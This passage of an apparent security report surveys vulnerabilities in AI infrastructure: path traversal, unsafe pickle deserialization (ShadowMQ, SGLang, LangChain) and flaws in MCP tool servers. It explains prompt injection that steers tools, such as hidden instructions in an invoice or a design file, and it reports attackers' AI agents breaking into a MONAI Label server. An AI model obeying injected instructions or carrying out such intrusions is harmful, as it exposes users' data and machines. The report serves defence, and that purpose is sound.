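Its transcription service limited the size of an uploaded recording but not the size of the decoded sound. OSV's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026) reports that a 25-megabyte file could expand to about 14.9 gigabytes. The flaw scored 6.5. It could make the server run out of memory and stop, interrupting other users' requests, but would not expose their data.

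According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-55646*, some versions of vLLM read an entire uploaded file into memory before checking whether it exceeded the size limit. The maintainers fixed this in version 0.24.0.

vLLM decoded at most 32 video frames by default, but NixOS describes a second way of loading frames that ignored this limit. A single request could contain thousands of frames, and the server would try to decode them all, which could crash it. Version 0.19.0 fixed this. To prevent such crashes, a server has to check an upload's size as the data arrives, and every decoding function has to stop as soon as its output grows too large.

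## Path traversal in uploads and model storage

A server that accepts a file usually has to save it under some name. If that name comes from outside the server, whoever supplied it may be able to choose where on the disk the file goes.

### When a name becomes a location

Suppose a chatbot keeps each customer's uploads in a separate folder. When a customer uploads a report, the server joins the folder's location to the report's name to get a path, the file's full location. The operating system treats the whole path as a set of directions, which can include a step up into the enclosing folder, though the programmer probably thinks of the name as a label. A name with enough of these steps leads out of the customer's folder to any other part of the disk. In some programming languages, a name can also bypass the folder if it is itself a full path.

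A program has a path traversal flaw if it uses a file name supplied by an outsider without checking that the resulting path is inside the intended folder. The flaw resembles server-side request forgery, but the outsider uses the server's access to the disk instead of its position on the network, and can reach anything the server's account can open.

Path traversal is a different flaw from a missing login, though the two often occur together. A server whose users all have passwords can still have a path flaw, because a login controls who may upload a file but doesn't check the path where the file will be written.

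Permitting too broad a folder is a separate problem from path traversal. If an operator gives a program access to the whole disk, every name stays inside the permitted folder, so checking names doesn't help. The operator has to choose a smaller folder. Tool servers that open files for a model can have either problem.

### Reading and writing

If the flaw is in a function that reads files, an attacker usually gets secrets, such as database passwords, API keys for a model provider or other users' conversations. The server keeps working as before, and the attacker gains control of a machine only if one of those secrets gives access to it.

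Writing files is usually worse than reading them, because a server's disk holds code and settings as well as data. A Python program loads its code from ordinary files, and the operating system uses other files to decide who may log in and which tasks to run on a schedule. An outsider who can replace one of these files may be able to run commands on the machine. Replacing a model file can have the same effect if loading its format can run code. The damage depends on the account the server runs under. If that account can write only to the upload folder, an attacker can damage other uploads but not the program, whereas with an administrator's account they can overwrite almost anything.

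Until version 2.9.4, Chainlit, a framework for building chat interfaces, had a flaw that let logged-in users download any file Chainlit itself could read. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22218*, a user could supply a file path as part of an item in a conversation, and the server would copy that file into the user's session for download.

CERT.hr's entry gives the flaw a severity score of 6.5, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-3515 · Chainlit · Chainlit* (2026) gives it 7.1. The scores differ because they use different versions of the CVSS scale. Both entries rate the loss of confidentiality as high and list no damage to the server's files or operation. Researchers at the security company Zafran found the flaw and another in the same framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainlit Security Flaws Highlight Infrastructure Risks in AI Apps*.

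Gradio, a library that researchers often use to put a model on a web page, had a similar flaw in 2024 (CVE-2024-1561), which its developers fixed in version 4.13.0. An outsider could make the server copy a private file into a folder of downloadable files. In both frameworks, a programmer who reviewed only the download function could easily have overlooked the flaw, because the missing check belonged in the code that copied the file.

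### Where outside text becomes a path

Programmers have known for decades to check the names of uploaded files. The software around generative models also builds paths from text that looks less like a file name.

Whoever makes a ZIP archive chooses the file names stored in it. MONAI, a framework for building medical imaging models, unpacked archives in many places without checking them. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58755* (2025) warns that a malicious archive could overwrite system files, and that MONAI's ability to download archives from links increased the risk. The flaw scored 8.8, and the maintainers fixed it in version 1.5.1.

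One function in that version still lacked the check. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-21851* (2026), similar download functions in the same project already used a safe unpacking routine. GitLab calls the omission an apparent "implementation oversight" and lists 1.5.2 as the fixed version.

**Model identifiers.** Ollama, a popular program for running models on a user's own computer, downloads them from a registry, a server that lists the pieces of each model. The registry identifies each piece by a digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents, and Ollama used the digest in the name of the file it saved. A genuine digest has 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. Before version 0.1.34, released in May 2024, Ollama did not check this format, so a malicious registry could supply a false digest that made Ollama write a file outside the intended folder.

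The security company Wiz found this flaw, CVE-2024-37032, and showed that it could lead to remote code execution. The danger was greatest when Ollama ran in a Docker container, where it ran as administrator by default and accepted connections from other machines without a login.

Ollama's developers could fix the flaw by rejecting anything that did not look like a digest, but that check did not protect the other names Ollama handled. They later fixed a path flaw that revealed which files existed on the server (CVE-2024-39722, in version 0.1.46) and another in the code that unpacked ZIP archives (CVE-2024-45436, in version 0.1.47).

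BentoML, a tool for packaging and serving models, had a path traversal flaw in how it handled a project's configuration file. GCVE's *BentoML has a Path Traversal via Bentofile Configuration* (2026) lists a fix in version 1.4.34.

A cache stores copies of files fetched from elsewhere, sometimes under names that an outsider can influence. stack.watch's *Auth Write Outside Docker Cache Path in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) reports that logged-in users could, under some conditions, write outside the folder where Artifactory caches container files. CISA lists this flaw as exploited. Artifactory is a general store for software packages, not an AI product, but a company that runs its inference servers in containers might well get those containers from such a store.

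**Tenants' storage volumes.** Beta9 is an open-source system that runs AI jobs for several customers, or tenants, on shared machines. When tenants deploy a program, they can attach a storage folder, called a volume. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-120308* (2026), Beta9's gateway built the folder's path on the host machine by joining pieces of text, including the tenant's volume name. A tenant could therefore use a misleading name to attach a folder that belonged to someone else, such as one with another tenant's data or the host's own files. Containers normally keep a job away from such files, but not when the gateway itself has attached the folder to the job.

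JFrog, the only rater, scored the flaw 9.9, partly because an attacker needed only an ordinary tenant's account and could do harm well beyond it. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.776 of the gateway and version 0.1.756 of the worker, which runs the jobs. As of November 1, 2026, the day the CVE appeared, OffSeq had no evidence of attacks.

An earlier flaw in Beta9's volume code was rated much less serious, at 6.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-69820* (2026) traces it to the function joinCleanPath, whose name suggests it was meant to make paths safe. The raters assumed that the attacker already had high privileges on the machine, although the same record describes a remote attacker.

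Daytona, which runs code written by AI models, had nearly the same flaw as Beta9. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54319 Daytona* explains that before version 0.186, Daytona built a host path from a volume's identifier, which could also be a name, without confining the result to a permitted folder. The developers of both systems may have thought of volume names as internal labels, but tenants could choose them.

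### Checking the path

Rejecting file names that contain the characters for "go up one folder" tends to fail as a defense against path traversal. Lists of forbidden network addresses tend to fail for the same reason: the same location can be written in many ways. Windows and Linux separate folders with different characters. Web software encodes some characters, and a server may decode them only after the check. A full path can lead to another folder without using the "go up" characters. A harmless-looking name can also refer to a symbolic link, an entry on the disk that points to a file somewhere else.

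Resolving the path before checking it is safer. The server joins the folder and the name, follows every upward step and link to find the real location, and then tests whether that location is inside the permitted folder. The test has to compare whole folder names, because a folder called "uploads-old" starts with the same letters as "uploads" but is not inside it.

The server must then open the same location it checked. vLLM had a similar problem with URLs, where its check and its download interpreted the same URL differently. Some risk remains if an outsider can create symbolic links inside the folder, because they might change one after the check but before the server opens the file. Some operating systems can remove this risk by opening the file and enforcing the folder's boundary in a single step.

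For ordinary uploads, a server can avoid most of the problem by saving each file under a random identifier instead of the supplied name, which it can keep in a database for display. This is harder with models, because a model often consists of several files that refer to one another by name. Because the server has to keep those names, it also has to check them.

### An exploited flaw in medical imaging software

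Research teams use MONAI Label, a separate program from the MONAI framework, to mark up medical scans and train imaging models. Its models outline what is already in a scan, so they are not generative in the way a chatbot or picture generator is.

The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) explains that the server added a supplied identifier to its storage folder's path and wrote the file without checking that the resulting path stayed inside the folder. The flaw, CVE-2026-133968, has a severity score of 9.8 and affects versions 0.8.5 and earlier. Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026) lists it under CWE-24, a narrower category than CWE-22, the general one for path traversal, so a search for CWE-22 alone could miss it.

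MONAI Label requires no login by default, which helps explain the high score. Even with the login on, an account with permission to annotate images is enough to exploit the flaw, according to Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026), which summarizes the project's advisory.

CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities on November 23, 2026. 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*, which checks the catalogue hourly, recorded the addition that day. Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) gives November 26 as the date by which agencies must act, a deadline that applies only to US federal civilian agencies.

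The public account of the attack comes from Amazon, whose researchers found an attacker's control panel open to the internet in September. Amazon linked the attacker to China with moderate confidence. The attacker had given AI agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to gain control. On the server running MONAI Label, the agents went from mapping the program's functions to writing files in about 11 minutes. Reed (2026) points out in *SecBlog Weekly 013* that they gained full control in a later session, although one headline suggested they had it within those 11 minutes.

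The maintainers added a fix to the public source code on October 19, but operators had no fixed release to install for more than a month. The fix requires uploads to resolve inside approved folders and rejects names that are empty or begin with a dot. Suriq dates the advisory to November 18 and the first fixed release, version 0.8.6, to November 22. Anyone who followed the source code could have learned of the flaw before then. Version 0.8.6 also added a missing check on the names of files inside uploaded archives, and version 0.8.8 fixed two more critical vulnerabilities three days later.

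The case is strong evidence that attackers exploit path traversal in AI software. A chatbot's file store could lack the same check when it saves a document, since the flaw did not depend on medical scans or the type of model. AI agents could presumably find it there about as quickly.

The MONAI Label break-in is weak evidence that attackers are seeking out generative AI. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same agents also spent about 16 hours on a university database and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another server, without success. The attacker apparently wanted any university machine the agents could take over, and one of those machines happened to be running MONAI Label. CISA's listing confirms that someone exploited the flaw but does not show how often. Amazon confirmed that one server was taken over this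 way and suspected a second break-in.

A university laboratory's server is also more like an inference server that a small group has set up for its own use than a large commercial chatbot, where uploads normally pass through a gateway and a dedicated security team may review the code. MONAI Label's developers, like those of Ray and PyTorch Distributed, did not intend their program to be exposed to the internet, but at least one university seems to have left it reachable by outsiders.

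## Unsafe deserialization of model files and internal messages

A running program holds a model as connected objects, such as layers, settings and lists of weights. To save the model or send part of it to another machine, the program serializes these objects, which means it converts them into a sequence of bytes. Deserialization rebuilds the objects from the bytes. It becomes dangerous when the bytes come from an untrusted source and the format allows them to make the program run code.

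### Why pickle can run code

JSON, a common text format, holds only plain data such as numbers, text and lists. Python's own format, pickle, also holds instructions for rebuilding objects, which Python carries out as it loads the file. For this reason, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, strongly discourages projects from using pickle.

The instructions have a legitimate purpose. For instance, an object may keep its weights in a separate file, so its pickle has to name the function that loads them. But *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle can call almost any Python function, including those that run operating system commands. Whoever made the file chooses the function, and that function runs before the program has a finished object to inspect.

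Security researchers have publicized the danger of pickle since 2011. Machine learning researchers adopted it anyway because they write most of their software in Python, which includes pickle, and it can save nearly any object without extra work. PyTorch, the main library for developing models, used pickle for model files, and developers built more specialized libraries on top of PyTorch.

Laboratories that train their own models can follow the usual advice to load pickle files only from trusted sources, but most people download models that someone else trained, because training from scratch is expensive. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosts millions of them, and users have often never heard of the publisher. Attackers sometimes give an upload nearly the same name as a well-known model. Researchers have found pickle models on the site that stole credentials or gave an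 outsider control of the downloader's machine. Users can't easily check a file themselves, since it may contain gigabytes of numbers.

### Safer file formats

Hugging Face released a replacement format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file stores only weight values, so a program needs very few operations to load it, and the format has passed independent security audits. GGUF, a popular format for language models that followed in August 2023, also stores only data.

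These formats have not yet displaced pickle. Kellas and colleagues studied Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained pickle files in March 2025. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle file for older software, so the unsafe copy remains available.

A later survey, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. That is much lower than the figure from Kellas and colleagues, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Kellas and colleagues also counted older repositories and identified formats by file extension alone. New publishers probably do use pickle less, but the old files remain. Pickle also isn't confined to obscure publishers. The most popular pickle model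 in *DITTO* came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

### Restricted loading in PyTorch

PyTorch also has a restricted loader for people who still need to open pickle files. It lets a file call only a short list of functions, which is enough to load most plain sets of weights. PyTorch's developers added it as an option in 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6.

In April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that a malicious file could run code even with restricted loading on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) scores the flaw's severity at 9.3 and lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. Ji'an Zhou, who found it, pointed out in the advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, that PyTorch's documentation had described restricted loading as safe. Users who had read the documentation and turned the option on therefore had less protection than they thought. Version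 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and also turned restricted loading on by default.

The restricted loader also rejects many legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model the loader would reject. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The maintainers of flair, a text-processing library, turned the restriction off so that its models would load. Flair users may not realize that PyTorch's default no longer protects them.

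In July 2026 CERT/CC reported that SGLang, an open-source inference server, could also undo the default by falling back to PyTorch's unrestricted loader when an operator updated a model's weights from Hugging Face (CVE-2026-15976).

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to make the list of permitted functions more precise. It analyzes the source code of each machine learning library to determine which functions a genuine model from that library needs. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones, considerably more than PyTorch's restricted loader did. Still, users have a strong reason to switch off a loader that refuses about one harmless model in five. Qin and colleagues point out that most of these refusals involved YOLO models, a family used to recognize objects in images.

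### Scanners for malicious pickles

A scanner examines a model file before anyone loads it and reports suspicious function calls. Hugging Face runs one called PickleScan on the files it hosts. Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan and two other scanners, ModelScan and Fickling, on about 700 harmless models. Of the files each could read, PickleScan wrongly flagged 25.4% and Fickling flagged 99.6%. ModelScan flagged 4.2%, but it could not scan about 30% of the test files.

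Scanners also miss malicious files. All three scanners failed to scan seven malicious examples from earlier research, even though machine learning software would have loaded them. ModelScan scanned two other malicious files that Qin and colleagues made but flagged neither. A failed scan is less dangerous than a false assurance, as long as the user notices the failure. On Hugging Face, 685 of the pickle files in the survey had no valid scan result, although Qin and colleagues inspected them and found nothing malicious.

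These errors are hard to avoid because the scanners mostly classify a file by the names of the functions it calls. YOLO models legitimately use a Python function that looks up an object's attributes by name, and a malicious file can use the same function. Hugging Face labelled 21 files in the survey "unsafe". All of them were harmless, and most were YOLO models.

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues propose, traces how a file would use each function without running the file, then asks a language model whether that use looks legitimate. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but the researchers built the benchmark themselves, and attackers could not adapt to the new scanner before the test. Prompt injection might also be a problem, because the language model reads some content from the attacker's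 file.

For now, a scan result, whether clean or a warning, is only weak evidence of whether a pickle is malicious. A safetensors file of the same model is the safer choice when one is available.

### ShadowMQ

Pickle can also be exploited when nobody downloads a model file. An inference server often consists of several processes, sometimes on different machines, that send one another messages. Many projects use the messaging library ZeroMQ for this. Its Python version, pyzmq, includes a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. If a process uses this function without checking who sent the message, anyone who can connect to the socket where it listens can run code on the machine.

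In 2024, the security company Oligo found unsafe deserialization in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. According to Oligo's *CVE-2024-50050*, Oligo reported the flaw on September 29, and Meta released a fix in version 0.0.41 eleven days later. Meta replaced pickle with JSON and a check on the type of each field. The flaw was in Llama Stack's default program for running models, so it did not affect operators who connected Llama Stack to an outside service such as AWS Bedrock.

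The maintainer of pyzmq agreed that the function is unsafe for untrusted data, but argued that Meta had made the unsafe choice by using it on an open socket. That seems fair, although the function's documentation gave programmers little warning at the time. The project has since added a warning and changed its examples to use signed messages.

In November 2025 Oligo Security reported nearly identical flaws in five more projects and called the pattern ShadowMQ. Three of the projects had responded by then, in different ways:

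- Modular replaced pickle in its Max server with msgpack, a compact data format (CVE-2025-60455).
- NVIDIA added message authentication to TensorRT-LLM, its software for running language models (CVE-2025-23254). The sender computes a code from each message and a secret key, and the receiver checks the code.
- vLLM's maintainers made a newer engine, the part of the server that runs the model, the default in place of the vulnerable one (CVE-2025-30165).

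Modular's repair is the most thorough, because the messages no longer contain instructions that Python could run. NVIDIA's repair blocks senders who lack the key, but an attacker who took over one process and obtained its key could presumably still send harmful messages to the others. vLLM's repair protects only operators who run the new default engine. Oligo counted the flaw as fixed, whereas The Hacker News said vLLM had not fixed it but had addressed it by changing the default. An operator who kept the old engine would have been wrong to rely on Oligo's description.

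The other two projects were SGLang, whose fixes Oligo called incomplete, and Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft that was still vulnerable. Neither had a CVE for the flaw at the time.

### How copying spread the flaw

Oligo's researchers traced much of the repetition to copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

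The evidence of copying starts with vLLM. Oligo's report does not show that vLLM's developers took their code from Meta's Llama Stack, and the two teams could easily have chosen the same convenient function independently. The report therefore does not establish that Meta's flaw was the root cause of the others, as The Hacker News presents it.

A flaw in copied code is harder to track than one in a shared library. When FFmpeg's developers fix a decoder, the fix can reach vLLM through a series of package updates, even if it takes months. But SGLang's list of required packages would not show that one of its files was copied from vLLM, so no update tool would alert SGLang's maintainers if vLLM fixed the original. They would have to remember where the file came from and check vLLM for fixes themselves.

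Oligo says open-source AI developers copy code because they are under pressure to make their software fast and because borrowing a working design from another project is normal. Copying is often sensible, since a well-tested file may have fewer bugs than a new one. Here it was dangerous because the borrowed code relied on an assumption about who could connect to it, and the new maintainers may never have examined that assumption.

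### The same flaw in 2026

SGLang's maintainers have continued to fix these flaws as researchers find more. On March 12, 2026, CERT/CC described three. Two were in optional features that unpickled messages from anyone who could connect, and the third was in a script for replaying crash records. Version 0.5.10 fixed all three.

Four months later, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported another in an optional backup feature (CVE-2026-14890). No patch was available, and the maintainers had not replied. On July 30 CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws, again without patches. In one of them (CVE-2026-15969), SGLang tried to block dangerous functions when it unpickled data from a request, but its list of forbidden functions was incomplete. A list of permitted functions would have been safer, for the same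 reason that a list of permitted domains is safer for a link fetcher.

The maintainers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack by July, but pickle was still the default for internal messages. CERT/CC advised operators to change that setting. Microsoft does not seem to have announced a fix for Sarathi-Serve.

The new SGLang flaws were in separate features, so copying probably doesn't explain them. Developers seem to use pickle whenever a new feature has to send objects between processes, and inference servers keep gaining such features. Many of these features divide a model's work among more machines, and each division adds a channel that someone has to secure. For example, one group of machines may process prompts while another generates the answers.

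Other projects fit this explanation, and CWE-502 appears 22 times in the 295 advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected. Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) describes a flaw in LightLLM, another inference server, which unpickled messages that arrived over WebSocket, so avoiding ZeroMQ would not have helped. KTransformers, a program for running large models, did use ZeroMQ and accepted messages on every network interface without requiring a login, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026).

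LMDeploy checked each message's type only after unpickling it, when any harmful code would already have run, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-76850* (2026). An outsider could also choose which machine LMDeploy connected to for its messages, much as in server-side request forgery, so a firewall that blocked only incoming connections to the messaging socket would not have been enough. Action1's *CVE-2026-76850* lists a fix in version 0.16.0 and notes that installations without the divided serving mode were safe.

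In October the same kind of flaw turned up in LMCache, which stores a model's intermediate computations so that servers can reuse them. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that no fix existed, while OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.3.9 up to, but not including, 0.5.6. A fix may have been released between the two reports.

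### Why one flaw scored both 6.3 and 9.3

Meta rated the Llama Stack flaw medium in severity, at 6.3 on version 3.0 of the CVSS scale. The security company Snyk rated it critical, at 9.8 on version 3.1 and 9.3 on version 4.0. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 are almost the same, so the disagreement is mainly about the flaw itself.

A CVSS version 3 score for a flaw like this one adds a number for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw to a number for how much damage results, then rounds the sum up to one decimal place. Tenable's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024) lists Meta's assumptions that an attacker needs some existing privileges and can do only limited damage. By the standard formula, these give 2.84 for ease and 3.37 for damage, or 6.3 after rounding. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) shows that the PyTorch flaw's 9.8 is based on an attacker who needs no privileges and can do severe damage of every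 kind, which gives 3.89 for ease and 5.87 for damage.

Most of the gap therefore comes from Meta's damage rating, which is hard to defend. Someone who can run code on an inference server can read users' prompts, alter the answers or shut the server down. CISA, whose assessment appears in the record from GCVE (2024), called the technical impact "total". If Meta had kept its assumption about privileges but rated the damage as severe, the score would have been 8.8.

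Meta's other assumption is more reasonable, at least for some installations. An attacker has to break in somewhere else first if the socket accepts messages only from the same machine or a closed network, but only needs to connect if the socket is open to the internet. A base score describes the software in general, so it doesn't reflect how exposed a particular installation is. CISA also recorded that it knew of no exploitation in October 2024 and judged that attackers could not automate the attack.

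Restrictive default settings don't always prevent exposure either. SGLang had another pickle flaw, CVE-2026-7301, in a socket that by default accepted connections only from the same machine. But Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* points out that every serving example in SGLang's official installation guide changed the setting to accept connections from anywhere. An operator who copied an example would have exposed the socket without deciding to.

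Whether a severity score applies to a server can also depend on optional features. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) gives 9.8 to one of SGLang's March flaws, which affects only servers with the image and video generation feature switched on. The score may be right for those servers. Checking which features are on and which sockets outsiders can reach would help operators more than sorting these flaws by score.

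### How many sockets are exposed

Oligo reported thousands of ZeroMQ sockets exposed to the public internet, some of them "clearly belonging to production inference servers". If most of these were vulnerable, the higher severity scores would apply to many deployments.

The count doesn't establish that. ZeroMQ is a general messaging library that programmers also use outside AI, and Oligo's search detected ZeroMQ but not whether the program behind it used pickle. Oligo didn't report how many of the sockets belonged to inference servers, or how many of those servers ran a vulnerable version. It also listed well-known companies that have adopted SGLang, but the list came from SGLang's own page and doesn't show that any of them had exposed a socket.

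Oligo also sells a product that detects attacks of this kind, and its report includes a section on how the product would stop them. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about the count and about Oligo's description of the servers as the backbone of companies' AI systems. It casts much less doubt on the flaws themselves, because Meta, NVIDIA and Modular changed their software in response, and anyone can read the open-source code.

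Some inference servers were probably exposed, but the number could be a few dozen or well over a thousand. Keeping internal sockets off public networks would take little effort and protect most of them.

### LangChain's own format

Replacing pickle does not remove the danger if data in the new format can still determine which objects a program builds. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents and other applications on language models, saves objects in its own format. It adds an internal marker to each one so that it can distinguish its own objects from ordinary content when it loads the data.

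NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) explains that LangChain's saving functions did not account for ordinary data that already contained this marker. If a user supplied such data, LangChain would save it unchanged and later rebuild it as if it were one of its own objects. As with Chainlit's file downloads, the missing check belonged in an earlier step, in this case the code that saved the data.

Yarden Porat reported the flaw on December 4, 2025, and named it LangGrinch, according to Security Affairs' *LangChain core vulnerability allows prompt injection and data exposure*. The maintainers fixed it in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. Security Affairs gives a severity score of 9.3, while the assumptions NIST recorded produce a score of 8.2. NIST rated loss of confidentiality as high and other damage as slight or absent, so it apparently saw the flaw mainly as a way to steal information.

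An agent often saves what its user typed along with text from web pages, documents and the model's own answers. The marker could presumably come from any of these, including an answer that an attacker shaped through prompt injection.

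## Plugins and tool servers that act on a model's requests

Prompt injection can also exploit older kinds of flaws through a model's tools. A tool is a function that a model can ask a program to run, such as opening a file or searching a database. Companies have also called tools plugins or, in ChatGPT, Actions. Many tools now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that the major model providers have adopted it.

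### How a tool call works

A chatbot or coding assistant that uses MCP contains a client that communicates with MCP servers. The client first requests a list of tools from each server. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that defines the arguments the tool accepts. The client gives this list to the model along with the user's request.

To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and a set of arguments. The client sends these to the server, which runs the tool and returns a result. The client adds the result to the model's input, and the model answers the user or calls another tool. If an argument was wrong, the client should pass the error back so that the model can retry with a corrected one. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled" because a model can choose and call them on its own.

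The server runs the tool with its own permissions. On a developer's laptop, the server often has the developer's permissions, so it can open any file the developer can.

The schema gives little protection, because it mostly describes data types. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a schema may describe both a web address and a database query as plain text. A file path that leads out of the permitted folder is also valid text. The tool's author has to write a separate check for each kind of argument.

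The specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs. It only recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call.

### Who controls the arguments

A model writes the arguments it sends to a tool after reading the user's request, web pages, documents and the results of other tools, any of which may contain instructions. A tool author who trusts those arguments is therefore also trusting whoever wrote that material. Web programmers learn early not to trust text submitted in a form, but tool authors can more easily forget the risk because the arguments come from a model the operator chose.

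Ananto and colleagues showed that an attacker could dictate the exact arguments of a tool call in six frameworks for building agents. Like Kennedy, they concluded that tools should not trust arguments supplied by a model, even when they fit the schema.

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy if it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Corgea's *MCP Security Best Practices* describes MCP servers as a textbook case. Suppose a company's assistant has a tool server that can read every employee's folder. If the server checks only that a request came from the assistant, any employee could get the payroll by asking the assistant for it. An outsider might get it too, by sending an invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant. Server-side request forgery also fits this definition, since a server's position on a private network is a kind of authority.

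Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term "confused deputy" for a narrower problem. Some MCP servers connect many clients to an outside service but identify themselves to that service as a single application. After a user approves one client, they may not see a consent screen for another, even one that an attacker registered. The attacker can then gain access to the user's account without involving a model. To prevent this, the MCP server has to ask the user to approve each client separately.

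The same guide covers another old web flaw, a missing ownership check. A server may give the model an identifier for stored data, such as a shopping cart, and the model sends the identifier back with later calls. The server must check that the cart belongs to the caller, because someone else could guess or steal the identifier.

### When an attacker needs the model

An outsider usually has to go through the model to reach a tool server that accepts messages only from a client on the same machine. With a server that accepts network connections, anyone who can connect may be able to send arguments directly.

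Some servers can be attacked both through the model and directly. Framelink's server, which has over 600,000 downloads, lets coding assistants read designs made in the program Figma. It built a command from text it had not checked (CVE-2025-53967). Kennedy explains that an attacker could place instructions in a design file for the assistant to read. A malicious website open in the developer's browser could also contact the server on the same machine, bypassing the assistant. A model that resisted every injection would have blocked only the first attack.

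*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including path traversal, database command injection, and SSRF that could reach cloud metadata services. It also found that 91.8% of the servers did not use OAuth, a common system for granting access, though some of these may have used another kind of login or offered only public information. The 68 vulnerabilities are good evidence that attackers can reach many old flaws in tool servers without manipulating a model.

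Severity scores are often based on one of these routes. CVE-2026-141591, made public on December 2, 2026, affects mcp-fetch-server, which downloads web pages for models. Its checks on an address and the IP address behind it did not reliably block internal destinations. OffSeq gives a score of 9.2, from a single rater. That score applies to an attacker who can reach the server over a network and needs no action from a user. This may be right for a shared server, but on a laptop a user would normally have to ask the model to read something first.

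The flaw affects versions from 1.1.0 until 1.2.0, which fixes it. The range presumably starts at 1.1.0 because that version introduced the faulty checks, so older versions may be no safer. The protocol's security guide advises client developers not to write IP checks by hand, which seems good advice for server developers too. OffSeq had no evidence of attacks.

### Anthropic's reference Git server

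The program Git records the history of a software project in a folder called a repository. Anthropic's reference Git server lets a model work with repositories on a user's machine. It is also an example for other developers to copy, so its mistakes can end up in their software.

Kennedy describes three flaws in it that became widely known in January 2026:

- A tool for creating repositories accepted any location on the disk (CVE-2025-68143).
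- A setting was supposed to limit the server to one repository, but the server did not check the paths in tool calls against it (CVE-2025-68145).
- The server passed arguments to Git's command line unchecked, so Git could mistake supplied text for one of its own options (CVE-2025-68144).

In version 2025.9.25, the maintainers removed the tool for creating repositories because they intended the server to work only on existing ones. The official record, MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025), gives the flaw a severity score of 6.5. The raters expected serious harm to other systems but none to the Git server itself, much as one would expect from a confused deputy. In December 2025, CISA knew of no exploitation.

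According to GitLab, version 2025.12.18 added the missing check, which resolves each requested path before comparing it with the permitted repository. Yarden Porat, who also found LangChain's LangGrinch flaw, reported the problem.

But one tool could still reach outside the repository. It added files to the project's next saved version using a Python library that did not check where the files were, so a private file from elsewhere on the disk could enter the project and be uploaded with it. GitLab lists the fix in version 2026.1.14, which instead uses Git's own command because it rejects files outside the repository.

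On October 28, 2026, the maintainers disclosed another way around the limit. A folder inside a repository can contain a small file that directs Git to a different repository. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) explains that the server followed such files and could read or change a repository outside its limit. Version 2026.10.28 fixed this. The project's instructions start the server with a command that doesn't specify a version, so users may not know whether they have the fix. A related advisory covers the reference server for ordinary files, where an existing protection stopped working.

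Four of these five Git server flaws let the model work outside the folder its user intended. Operators see a single folder setting, but developers have to enforce it in every tool and for every way Git can refer to another folder. Two servers can also be more dangerous together than alone. Kennedy mentions an attack that needed both the Git server and the file server, and suggests that security teams assess such combinations.

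### The dispute over STDIO

An MCP client can exchange messages with a server in two main ways. It can connect over HTTP, the protocol that websites use, or it can start the server as a program on its own machine and communicate through standard input and output (STDIO). To start the program, the client runs a command from its configuration, so whoever writes the configuration chooses which command runs.

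In April 2026 the security company OX Security called this a systemic vulnerability in Anthropic's protocol. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 14 named products and three unnamed ones that passed on commands without adequate checks. Many were web applications where a user could add an MCP server by filling in a form, and the application would run the command on its own machine. Some required no login. Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications, required one, but anyone could register.

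Anthropic disagreed that this was a flaw. It replied, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default," according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes OX's account. LangChain replied that application authors are responsible for checking input from untrusted sources. The developers of FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, said the specification calls for starting a program.

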